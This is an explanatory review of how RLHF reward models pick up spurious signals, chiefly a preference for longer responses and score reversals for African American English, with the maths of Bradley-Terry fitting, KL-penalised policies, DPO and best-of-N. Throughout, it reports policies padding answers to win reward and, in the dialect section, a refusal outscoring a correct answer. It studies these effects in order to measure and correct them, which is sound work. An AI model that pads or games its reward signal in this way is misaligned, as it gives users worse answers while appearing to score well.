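# Spurious preference signals in reward models: length bias and disparities for dialect speakers

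## How reward models learn from preferences and what makes a signal spurious

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on judgements of which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, and now run it alongside training on tasks with checkable answers, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A reward model can pick up any feature that tends to accompany the preferred response, whether or not that feature makes the response better. Among such features, researchers have studied length most and dialect much less.

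An answer's length can raise or lower the score a reward model gives it, even when its correctness doesn't change. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared short answers with wordier versions. In one pair, a ten-word answer on the health benefits of regular exercise mentions heart health, muscles and stress, while a 41-word version turns stronger muscles into "muscular fortification through resistance training". The models tested ranked the wordier version first in 60.1% of such pairs. The long exercise answer is not pure padding, since it also mentions jogging and a daily half hour. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) ran a cleaner test on grade-school mathematics, where padding doesn't change whether an answer is correct. An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance at scoring a correct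 answer of about 170 words above a wrong one of similar length. When the researchers padded the correct answer to about 480 words, it usually scored higher than the wrong one. Several newer reward models made the opposite error and gave the padded answers lower scores.

The dialect case concerns African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak, and Standard American English (SAE), which US schools and institutions treat as the norm. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to reword SAE prompts and responses in AAE. Given the question "What is identity theft?", one model scored a sound definition above a refusal to answer. When the question became "What identity theft?" and both responses were reworded to match, the refusal scored higher. Another model, given a prompt to divide 45 by 9, ranked the correct answer, 5, above 22.5 in SAE but below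 it in AAE. Mire and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such reversals happen. The rewording was also imperfect, as AAE-speaking linguistics students rated one of the two rule sets 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

### From preference pairs to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers start with a language model they have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The prompt, the "chosen" response and the "rejected" response form a preference pair. Developers train the reward model on many thousands of these pairs. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. Finally, the language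 model, now called the policy, learns to produce responses that score well.

Preference labels do not always come from a person comparing two responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three public datasets. Human annotators labelled one of them. In another, the "chosen" answer was whichever had more upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and in the third, a language model wrote the rejected answers under instructions to be unhelpful. None of the datasets' labels include the reason for the preference. An annotator who picks a response because it is correct leaves the same record as one who picks it because it looks thorough. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* makes the related point that helpfulness, honesty and much else are all compressed into one number.

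To get from choices to numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

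Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) averaged over all pairs. A pair's loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The gradient on the scores is nearly three times as large in the second case.

A reward model can lower this loss by rewarding any feature that is more common among chosen responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. If a reward model could use only the presence of a list to predict these choices, it would minimise its loss by giving every list a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. A real reward model uses many other features, so the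 size of its list bonus depends on how well those features explain the same choices. It can learn a bonus for length in a similar way.

The Bradley-Terry model also hides disagreement among annotators. A 73% preference may mean that every annotator is unsure, or that 73% of annotators are certain and the rest are equally certain of the opposite. The fitted reward gap is 1 in both cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore treats the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. If a minority of annotators have different tastes, the only effect of their choices is a small shift in the shared score.

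### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose two responses to the same prompt score 2 and 1. Adding 10 to both makes the scores 12 and 11, but the gap is still 1, so the predicted probability that the first response is preferred is still 73%. In general, a reward r(x, y) and a shifted reward r(x, y) + f(x), where f depends only on the prompt x, fit any set of preference pairs equally well.

Statisticians know this property from older uses of the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that fixing one constant determines all the scores, provided that a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. Preference data for language models don't meet that condition because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. A neural network still outputs a level for each prompt, but the comparisons don't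 determine it.

A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. A researcher who pools scores across prompts and correlates them with length may be measuring arbitrary differences between prompts as well as the effect of length. Similarly, if a tester rewords both the prompt and the response in a dialect and the score drops, part of the drop may be an offset that doesn't affect training. This objection doesn't apply to the identity-theft case, where the ranking of two responses to the same prompt changed.

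The offset has no effect on the policy either. In the last stage of RLHF, the policy maximises its expected reward minus a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution. The best policy is

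π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. In other words, the optimum takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by exp(reward/β). Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every response to that prompt by the same factor, which Z(x) then cancels.

The optimal policy depends strongly on β. Suppose the starting model writes a concise answer 80% of the time and a padded one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the padded one higher by 1. The optimal policy pads 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference among people, but with β = 0.1 it makes padding nearly certain. Training runs of a few hundred steps may not reach this optimum, but they move towards it.

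The size of the reward gaps also matters in the formula. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore still produce different policies.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, solves the same formula for the reward, r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x), and drops the last term because it depends only on the prompt. The remaining term is an implicit reward, which DPO fits to the preference pairs by adjusting the policy directly, with no separate reward model. The identity-theft reversal came from an implicit reward of this kind, so skipping the reward model does not remove the problem.

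### When a signal is spurious

A spurious signal is a feature that changes the reward but, with everything else about the response held fixed, does not change the response's quality. Lamparth and colleagues formalise the condition on quality. They call a feature spurious if the expected true quality of a response, given the prompt and all the response's other features, does not depend on that feature. They define this relative to a particular collection of texts, which is necessary because the same feature can affect quality in one collection and not in another. For example, bullet points may add nothing to answers about history but improve cooking instructions a good deal.

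Preference pairs alone are not enough to identify which features are spurious, because many different reward functions explain the same choices. Researchers therefore use an outside standard, which varies between studies. Fein and colleagues used correctness. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the majority vote of three people on each of their constructed pairs. The models' choices conflicted with the majority vote in 39.4% of comparisons across length and four other features. The features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices.

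Comparing reward models with the human majority is a reasonable way to find bias, but it misses any bias that people and reward models share. In the same study, the reward models disagreed with people least on list formatting, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. Whether this shared preference is a bias depends on whether the lists helped readers, which a majority vote doesn't measure.

Some features have no connection with quality. For example, Fein and colleagues found that the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list shifts the scores of current reward models. Removing this effect completely would not discard any information about quality.

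Length is a harder case because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, and Singhal and colleagues allow that length can be a legitimate thing to optimise. In one of their sample outputs, a model asked which mixture a magnet would separate answered paper cups and plastic cups before RLHF. Afterwards it correctly answered iron nails and aluminium nails, but added about 150 words, some of them wrong about the physics. In another, a one-sentence answer about why adults do not roll out of bed grew into a paragraph with advice on medication. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that length may not count as spurious under the formal definition, because it carries some information about quality. The term length bias is narrower and covers only the change in reward that comes from length itself rather than from quality, which can go in either direction. A correction that removes every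 effect of length also removes the information it carries about quality.

Rewording "he is tired" as "he tired" in African American English (AAE) doesn't change whether the statement is true. In that respect, dialect resembles the position of an option in a list. But errors tied to option order affect users at random, whereas errors tied to AAE repeatedly affect the same people because dialect marks a social group. It is also less obvious how a neutral reward model would score dialect. A user who writes in AAE may or may not want a reply in AAE, so the dialect of a response can affect how much that user likes it even when the content is identical.

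### African American English

AAE has its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Not all Black Americans speak it, and many who do also use SAE and move between the two. Like any variety, AAE follows grammatical rules, and three of them come up often in tests of language models. Copula deletion is the omission of "is" or "are", as in "she working". Negative concord is the use of several negative words to express a single negation, as in "I can't tell you nothing", and it also occurs in Spanish and Russian. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "she be singing" means that she often sings, whereas "she singing" means that she is singing now. SAE makes a similar distinction through the verb form, with "she sings" and "she is singing". An annotator who reads "be" as a mistake loses part of the meaning, and a tester who wants two texts that differ only in dialect has to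 pair "she be singing" with "she sings", not "she is singing".

Studies use several names for these varieties. Mire and colleagues use African American Language (AAL), which they describe as the more recently preferred term. Others use African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which refers to the less formal end of the range. Mire and colleagues also prefer White Mainstream English to SAE because, they argue, "standard" presents white speakers' habits as neutral. The labels overlap enough to compare results across them, but the texts can differ more than the labels do. One dataset may contain tweets or transcribed speech, while another contains SAE sentences that a program has reworded.

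## How a preference for longer responses enters the reward model

In the public datasets that researchers have checked, the chosen response is usually the longer of the two. Singhal and colleagues measured this with a rule that always picks the longer response. The rule agreed with 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, a human-labelled set of long answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% in the Stack Exchange data, and 63.1%, the highest figure, in RLCD, where the rejected answers are deliberately unhelpful. A language model prompted to be unhelpful probably writes less, which would explain the larger imbalance in RLCD.

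These figures aren't far above the 50% expected from guessing, but the reward models Singhal and colleagues trained on the same data agreed with only 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the labels on held-out pairs. Picking the longer response, which requires no training, therefore achieves between 44% and 50% of the trained models' improvement over guessing.

Some later data show a stronger preference for wordy answers. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) examined MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each labelled by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Another language model judged which response in each pair was wordier. The share of pairs in which experts preferred the wordier response was 30 to 32 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the other. The gap was 37 points for non-experts and 38 for GPT-4 Turbo. If a tie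 counts as half a win, the wordier response won about 65% of the time with experts and 69% with GPT-4 Turbo. It won about 58% of the time on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and the non-experts may follow simpler rules than the experts. Random errors could also contribute, because they shrink any measured preference for longer responses, and a language model may label more consistently than people. Under either explanation, a developer who replaces expert labels with labels like GPT-4 Turbo's gives the reward model a clearer signal to reward length, while replacing non-experts' labels changes little.

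### From the labels to the scores

Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and measured how their reward models' scores correlated with response length. They computed the correlation within each prompt, so arbitrary differences in reward between prompts can't affect it. The correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. At 0.72, length accounts for about half of the variation in reward among responses to the same prompt.

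Labels that favour the longer response only 55.7% of the time can produce such a strong correlation between length and reward because the correlation also depends on how much other features vary the reward. The calculation that gave lists a bonus of 0.64 gives the longer response a bonus of only ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. Suppose that one standard deviation of length adds 0.2 to the reward, and that all other features together vary it by a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation with length is then 0.71. If the model also learns to recognise correctness and relevance, so that other features vary the reward by 0.6, the correlation falls to 0.32 with the same bonus for length. A high correlation can therefore mean that a reward model has learned little besides length.

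Singhal and colleagues found signs of this during training. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's reward after every pass through the data except the first, then averaged the results. For most pairs the average gap was close to zero, so the model barely distinguished the two responses. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, both when this matched the annotator's choice (a positive gap) and when it contradicted it (a negative gap).

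Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the better answer is also the longer one, has a disproportionate effect on training and teaches the reward model that longer is better. The model is most confident on pairs that fit this rule and most wrong on pairs that break it, but the same would be true if it had learned the rule evenly from all the data. Removing the easy pairs tests their explanation more directly, and they tried this along with two other changes to the data. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, then its within-prompt correlation with length.

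| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Training on only the low-confidence half of the pairs hardly changed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT, so easy pairs can't be the only source of the preference for longer responses there. On Stack Exchange, the correlation fell substantially, but accuracy also fell by more than ten points.

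Balancing removes pairs until, at each size of length difference, the longer response wins as often as it loses. On WebGPT, this eliminated the positive correlation with length but left a model that did little better than guessing. Part of the lost accuracy may come from the test, because if the held-out labels also favor longer responses, a model that ignores length misses about six points it could have gained by preferring them. The rest of the loss suggests that the original model had learned little about WebGPT answers apart from their length. The Stack Exchange result is more hopeful, since the balanced model kept an accuracy of 61.9% with almost no correlation.

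Balancing barely reduced the correlation on RLCD, possibly because it equalises only the lengths. The deliberately unhelpful answers probably lack specifics too, so a reward model can learn to reward specifics, and responses with more of them tend to be longer. RLCD responses are also short, averaging 45 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 169 in WebGPT and 236 in the Stack Exchange data. An extra sentence is more likely to add something useful to a 45-token answer than to a longer one.

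Adding mismatched pairs gave the best results. Each pair labels the rejected answer to one prompt as better than the chosen answer to a different prompt. The pairs are meant to make the reward model more robust, and they teach it to prefer on-topic answers. They may also directly counter the preference for longer answers, because chosen answers are longer on average and these pairs label them as worse. Policies trained against most of the altered reward models still wrote longer responses than before.

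A reward model can also bring stylistic preferences with it from earlier training. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, studied two versions of an open reward model, one from before and one from after training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 Turbo marked every response for 19 features. Revel and colleagues then regressed the rewards on these marks, with a separate constant for each prompt to absorb its offset:

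r = α(prompt) + Σ β(feature) · [1 if the response has the feature, otherwise 0].

The coefficient β, called the feature's imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same. Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence, classed as an unintended feature, from 1.40 to 0.81. The model had therefore already learned to reward eloquence from earlier training data, which included WebGPT, and HH-RLHF only weakened the effect.

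After this training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. Some of those labels may be mistaken or arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that it ranked wrongly both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that noise in the dataset is partly responsible. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also share a bias. When the same version of GPT-4 Turbo labelled MultiPref, it favoured wordy answers at least as much as any group of annotators did.

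### Whether length deserves a reward

Annotators often have a good reason to choose a longer answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality of a response into two parts. Desirability is the probability that an evaluator will accept the response. It depends on such things as correctness, consistency and tone, and they take it to be independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response given the instruction, which they measure by conditional entropy. Their central assumption is

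Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x),

where Q is the quality of response z to instruction x, D is desirability and H is information mass. On this account, length affects preference only because longer responses tend to contain more information.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the short answer is "Boil it for nine minutes." A fifteen-word answer is "Boil it for six minutes for a runny yolk or ten for a firm one." The ten extra words let the reader choose, so information mass rises and the answer improves. Another fifteen-word answer is "When you are boiling an egg, the right time to boil it is nine minutes." Its extra words mostly repeat the question, so they are predictable and add almost no information. A reward model that favors length gives both fifteen-word answers the same length bonus.

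Repeating a response exactly is the extreme case of adding length without information. By the chain rule for entropy, a response followed by its own copy has an information mass of H(z | x) + H(copy | z, x), and the last term is zero because the original determines the copy. Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Answers made of three copies of the original lost to the original more often than they won. Long answers full of loosely related detail also lost. When the researchers asked for detailed answers, these beat GPT-4's ordinary ones, while concise answers lost.

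People's judgements followed the same pattern. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, the concise versions won 10.8% of the time with human judges and 16.0% with GPT-4 as judge, while the detailed versions won 61.6% and 65.8%. People therefore penalised concise answers at least as heavily as GPT-4 did. When Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with reference answers of similar length, the concise versions won 29.6% of the time with human judges and the detailed ones 56.0%. A good part of the concise answers' disadvantage had come from competing with longer ones.

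The weakness of this account is that entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, not how useful it is. A third fifteen-word answer could be "Boil it for nine minutes. Hens lay fewer eggs in winter because days are shorter." The second sentence is informative but doesn't help the cook. The formula can lower the answer's score for it only through desirability, which is how Hu and colleagues explain why their long answers with loosely related detail failed. But then adding words can change desirability as well, so the two parts of the formula are no longer independent.

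Hu and colleagues' account also makes their own evidence on reward models harder to interpret. Ten commonly used reward models tended to score GPT-4's detailed answers highest and its concise ones lowest, which they present as length bias. But those scores may have been right if the detailed answers contained more of what people wanted to know. Comparing detailed with concise answers can't show whether content or length explains the scores, because both change together.

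### What the labels reward at a fixed length

Statistical control for length offers a partial way to separate the two. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied it to seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They converted each response into a numerical representation of its meaning and subtracted one response's representation from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complex data with a few active features at a time, then reduced each difference to about four features out of a possible 32. A language model put each feature into words. Finally, they estimated each feature's effect on the label with a logistic regression that includes the difference in word count:

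P(first response preferred) = σ(α + β · feature + γ · length difference).

The length term lets β estimate how much a feature affects preference between responses of equal length. Otherwise, features that correlate with length would show up as preferences.

On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which one model writes four deliberately different answers to each prompt, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. Heavily formatted answers are often long, so some of the apparent preference for length in the raw labels may be a preference for structure. Findeis and colleagues found that structured formatting and verbosity were the two traits Chatbot Arena voters favoured most.

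Other preferences varied across datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Annotators within the same dataset also disagreed. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs, although annotators overall strongly preferred lists. A reward model trained on a mixture of such data receives contradictory signals about style.

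Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that a dataset expresses from those it can measure at all. If the two responses in every pair share a feature, the labels contain no information about preferences for it. Similarly, a reward model can learn the difference between more words and more content only if the dataset includes pairs in which the longer response adds nothing but padding. If longer responses nearly always contain more content, a reward for words and a reward for content fit the labels about equally well.

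In one of their examples, from Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason. The responses had brought it up unprompted, for instance when advising a beginner on building a website. Annotators were right to reject the digression, but a reward model could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even when a user asks about it.

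### Where people and reward models disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers meant to differ only in length, which ordinary datasets lack. They told GPT-4o to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, and then had it shorten the result. They compared the lengthened version with the shortened one, so both texts were rewrites and neither had the advantage of being an original. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%.

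Hu and colleagues' human judges favoured detailed answers, while Bharadwaj and colleagues' annotators tended to reject lengthened ones, probably because the detailed answers contained more information and the lengthened ones contained mostly extra words. The reward models tested in the two studies gave higher scores to both kinds of longer answer.

People leaned towards the shorter answers, but the human figure is imprecise. It rests on 89 pairs with a clear majority, so sampling error is about ten points in either direction. Annotators also agreed less about length than about any of the other four features. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three annotators agreed on only about one pair in six. Even so, the gap between people and reward models is too large for sampling error to explain.

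An imbalance in the training labels doesn't fully explain the gap either. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the correlation between length and the labels was about the same as in the constructed pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter version. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models turn slight patterns in their data into much stronger preferences. Features related to length, such as jargon, could also contribute. When only one response in a training pair used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Lengthening an answer can introduce jargon, as it did with "muscular fortification" in the exercise example, so a reward for technical vocabulary would look like a reward for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues later reduced the models' preference for the longer version by training them on extra pairs in which the biased response loses.

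Bharadwaj and colleagues found the same tendency in general-purpose language models used as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with human majorities most on length and vagueness. Lamparth and colleagues treat human and AI labels as separate standards because estimates of how much a reward model relies on length depend on which labels are used. A developer who trains a reward model on judgements from one of these models and checks it against another's could miss a length bias that all three share.

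## How training against the reward model lengthens responses

A length bias in a reward model affects a policy only when training or sampling selects for high scores. The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A length bonus b therefore multiplies the odds of the longer of two otherwise equal responses by exp(b/β). With a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If the starting model writes the longer response 1% of the time, the optimal policy would write it 60% of the time.

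A reward bonus of 0.5 for the longer response corresponds to people choosing it only 62% of the time. The slight imbalance in the WebGPT labels would fit a smaller bonus of 0.23, but at the same β, even that bonus multiplies the odds of the longer response by about ten.

The same exponential applies to real differences in quality, so good answers gain too. The length bonus does harm when it is larger than the difference in quality. If a short answer deserves 0.3 more reward than a long one, but the long one gets a bonus of 0.5, the long answer leads by 0.2 and its odds rise by a factor of 7.4. Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that independent errors in preference labels average out, while a systematic shift can persist in the reward model and change the odds between responses.

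Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem covers any bounded trait of a response. If the trait is length, ℓ, the average change on a prompt is

E[ℓ under π*] − E[ℓ under π_ref] = Cov(ℓ, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is over the starting model's own responses to that prompt. When β is large, the change is approximately Cov(ℓ, r)/β, and this simpler formula is exact if length and reward follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose that responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 30 tokens in length and 0.2 in reward, and that the two correlate at 0.72, as they did on average for WebGPT. With β = 0.1, the average response grows by 43 tokens.

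The formula also shows that training cannot lengthen responses if the starting model always writes answers of the same length, because it can only select among those answers. The direction of the change can depend on β. When β is small, exp(r/β) gives most weight to the highest rewards, so a few long answers with exceptional scores can lengthen the output even if long answers score worse on average.

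A similar condition applies to rewards for correctness. *Cliff* (2026) analyses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and finds that it trains the model to write longer answers only when the correct answers in the sample are longer than the incorrect ones. A reward model that gives a bonus for length can have the same effect even when the extra words add nothing.

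### Best-of-N and DPO

Best-of-N uses a reward model without changing the policy's weights. Shapira and colleagues show that it multiplies a response's probability by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. Since U is at most 1, no response can become more than N times as likely. If the longer response appears 1% of the time and always scores higher, best-of-8 returns it 7.7% of the time, compared with 60% for the KL-penalised policy above. The two methods differ less when long responses are already common. If they make up 20% of samples, best-of-8 returns one 83% of the time, compared with 97% for the KL-penalised policy.

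Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the samples. If responses are otherwise equal, a length bonus of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as one of 0.5, and doubling every reward doesn't change which response is chosen. The pressure toward high-reward responses grows slowly with N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an upper limit of ln N − (N−1)/N on the KL divergence from the starting model, or about 1.2 for 8 samples and 3.2 for 64. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-N with the exponential formula and an effective β that shrinks roughly as 1/√(ln N). On that approximation, halving the effective β of best-of-8 would take about 4,096 samples.

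DPO has no such ceiling. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on HH-RLHF and a dataset of human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. After training, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers, as the exponential formula predicts.

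The implicit reward showed little or no correlation with length on the responses in the preference datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers that the trained models wrote. A developer who examined the implicit reward only on the preference pairs would therefore have missed most of the length bias.

Some of the sensitivity to length may come from DPO's formula. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out that the implicit reward sums one term per token. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, the total is 1 for a 100-token response and 2 for a 200-token response, before multiplying by β. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the optimisation itself is sensitive to length, and its modified DPO shortened outputs by 10% to 40%.

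### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this effect in 2023, using 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. They trained policies against their three reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for RLHF. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. DPO also lengthened responses, but by less, to 164, 248 and 68 tokens respectively.

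The WebGPT result is surprising because the researchers capped responses at 156 tokens during training. When they raised the cap to 256 for testing, the policy's average response was much longer than any it had produced in training. The Stack Exchange responses had little room to grow because they started close to the 256-token limit.

PPO doesn't lengthen responses under every reward. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, a goal that a short refusal often meets. The model's scores correlated negatively with response length (about −0.3), and PPO against it did not produce longer responses.

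To find how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped responses by length into 20-token buckets. Within each bucket, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's, then averaged these differences across buckets, weighting each bucket by the number of responses it held from both models. The result estimates how much reward would have risen if lengths had stayed the same.

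Suppose 80 of the starting model's 100 responses are short and score 0, and the other 20 are long and score 1. The average is 0.2. After training, 20 are short and score 0.1, and 80 are long and score 1.1, so the average is 0.9. Reward has risen by 0.7 overall but by only 0.1 within each length group, so 14% of the gain is independent of length.

In the actual runs, the share of the reward gain not due to length was 2% on WebGPT, 53% on Stack Exchange and 27% on RLCD. The first two figures are uncertain because the starting model and the trained policy produced few responses of similar length on those datasets. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis on policies trained with a stronger KL penalty, whose lengths overlapped more with the starting model's, and found shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. The cap on length probably raised the Stack Exchange figures because the policy had to gain reward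 in other ways. The method also attributes gains from useful content to length if that content makes a response longer, so the 98% attributed to length on WebGPT isn't necessarily due to padding.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|.

The reward is highest at a target length L, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators compared each trained policy's responses with its starting model's on 500 prompts and picked the better response for each. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, then its average response length in tokens.

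| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58%, 230 | 58%, 257 | 63%, 94 |
| PPO with the length reward | 56%, 118 | 59%, 252 | 64%, 98 |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53%, 167 | 58%, 248 | 51%, 163 |
| Longest of 8 samples | 48%, 141 | 57%, 249 | 52%, 117 |

The length reward nearly matched the reward model on every dataset, and differences of one or two points are within sampling error. The reward models may have taught the policy little of value besides length. But the simulated annotators were OpenAI models with various prompts, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour long responses themselves. Annotators with that bias could miss improvements that a learned reward made and a length reward didn't. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human judgements of the same responses.

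A bias towards length can't fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won 56% of comparisons with responses averaging 118 tokens, whereas the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so a policy that has to stay close to that model must lengthen its responses in more natural ways, such as adding description. This explanation fits the results on RLCD, where responses grew to 163 tokens without a KL penalty but won only 51% of comparisons.

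### Limiting length during PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO without changing the reward model. The first raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. The second discarded responses more than 24 tokens longer than roughly the starting average and replaced them with others from the same batch. The third penalised length directly, and the fourth standardised the rewards by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. The next table gives win rates against ordinary PPO, so a figure below 50% means that the simulated annotators preferred ordinary PPO more often. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

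| Training | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Long responses dropped | 127 tokens, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Standardised rewards | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |

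On WebGPT, dropping long responses or standardising rewards shortened the average response by about 100 tokens and barely lowered the win rate. Most of the length that ordinary PPO had added there therefore did little to raise the win rate, even though the judges may favour long answers. These methods worked less well on other datasets, and every successful run still produced longer responses than the starting model.

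A stronger KL penalty weakens the effect of every rewarded feature, correctness as well as length. Under the exponential formula, tripling β from 0.04 to 0.12 cuts the effect of a 0.1 advantage from a factor of 12 to a factor of 2.3, whether the advantage comes from padding or from a better answer. Standardising rewards has a similar drawback, since rescaling every reward is equivalent to changing β. A length penalty is more selective, but Lamparth and colleagues argue that it can redirect training towards other biases.

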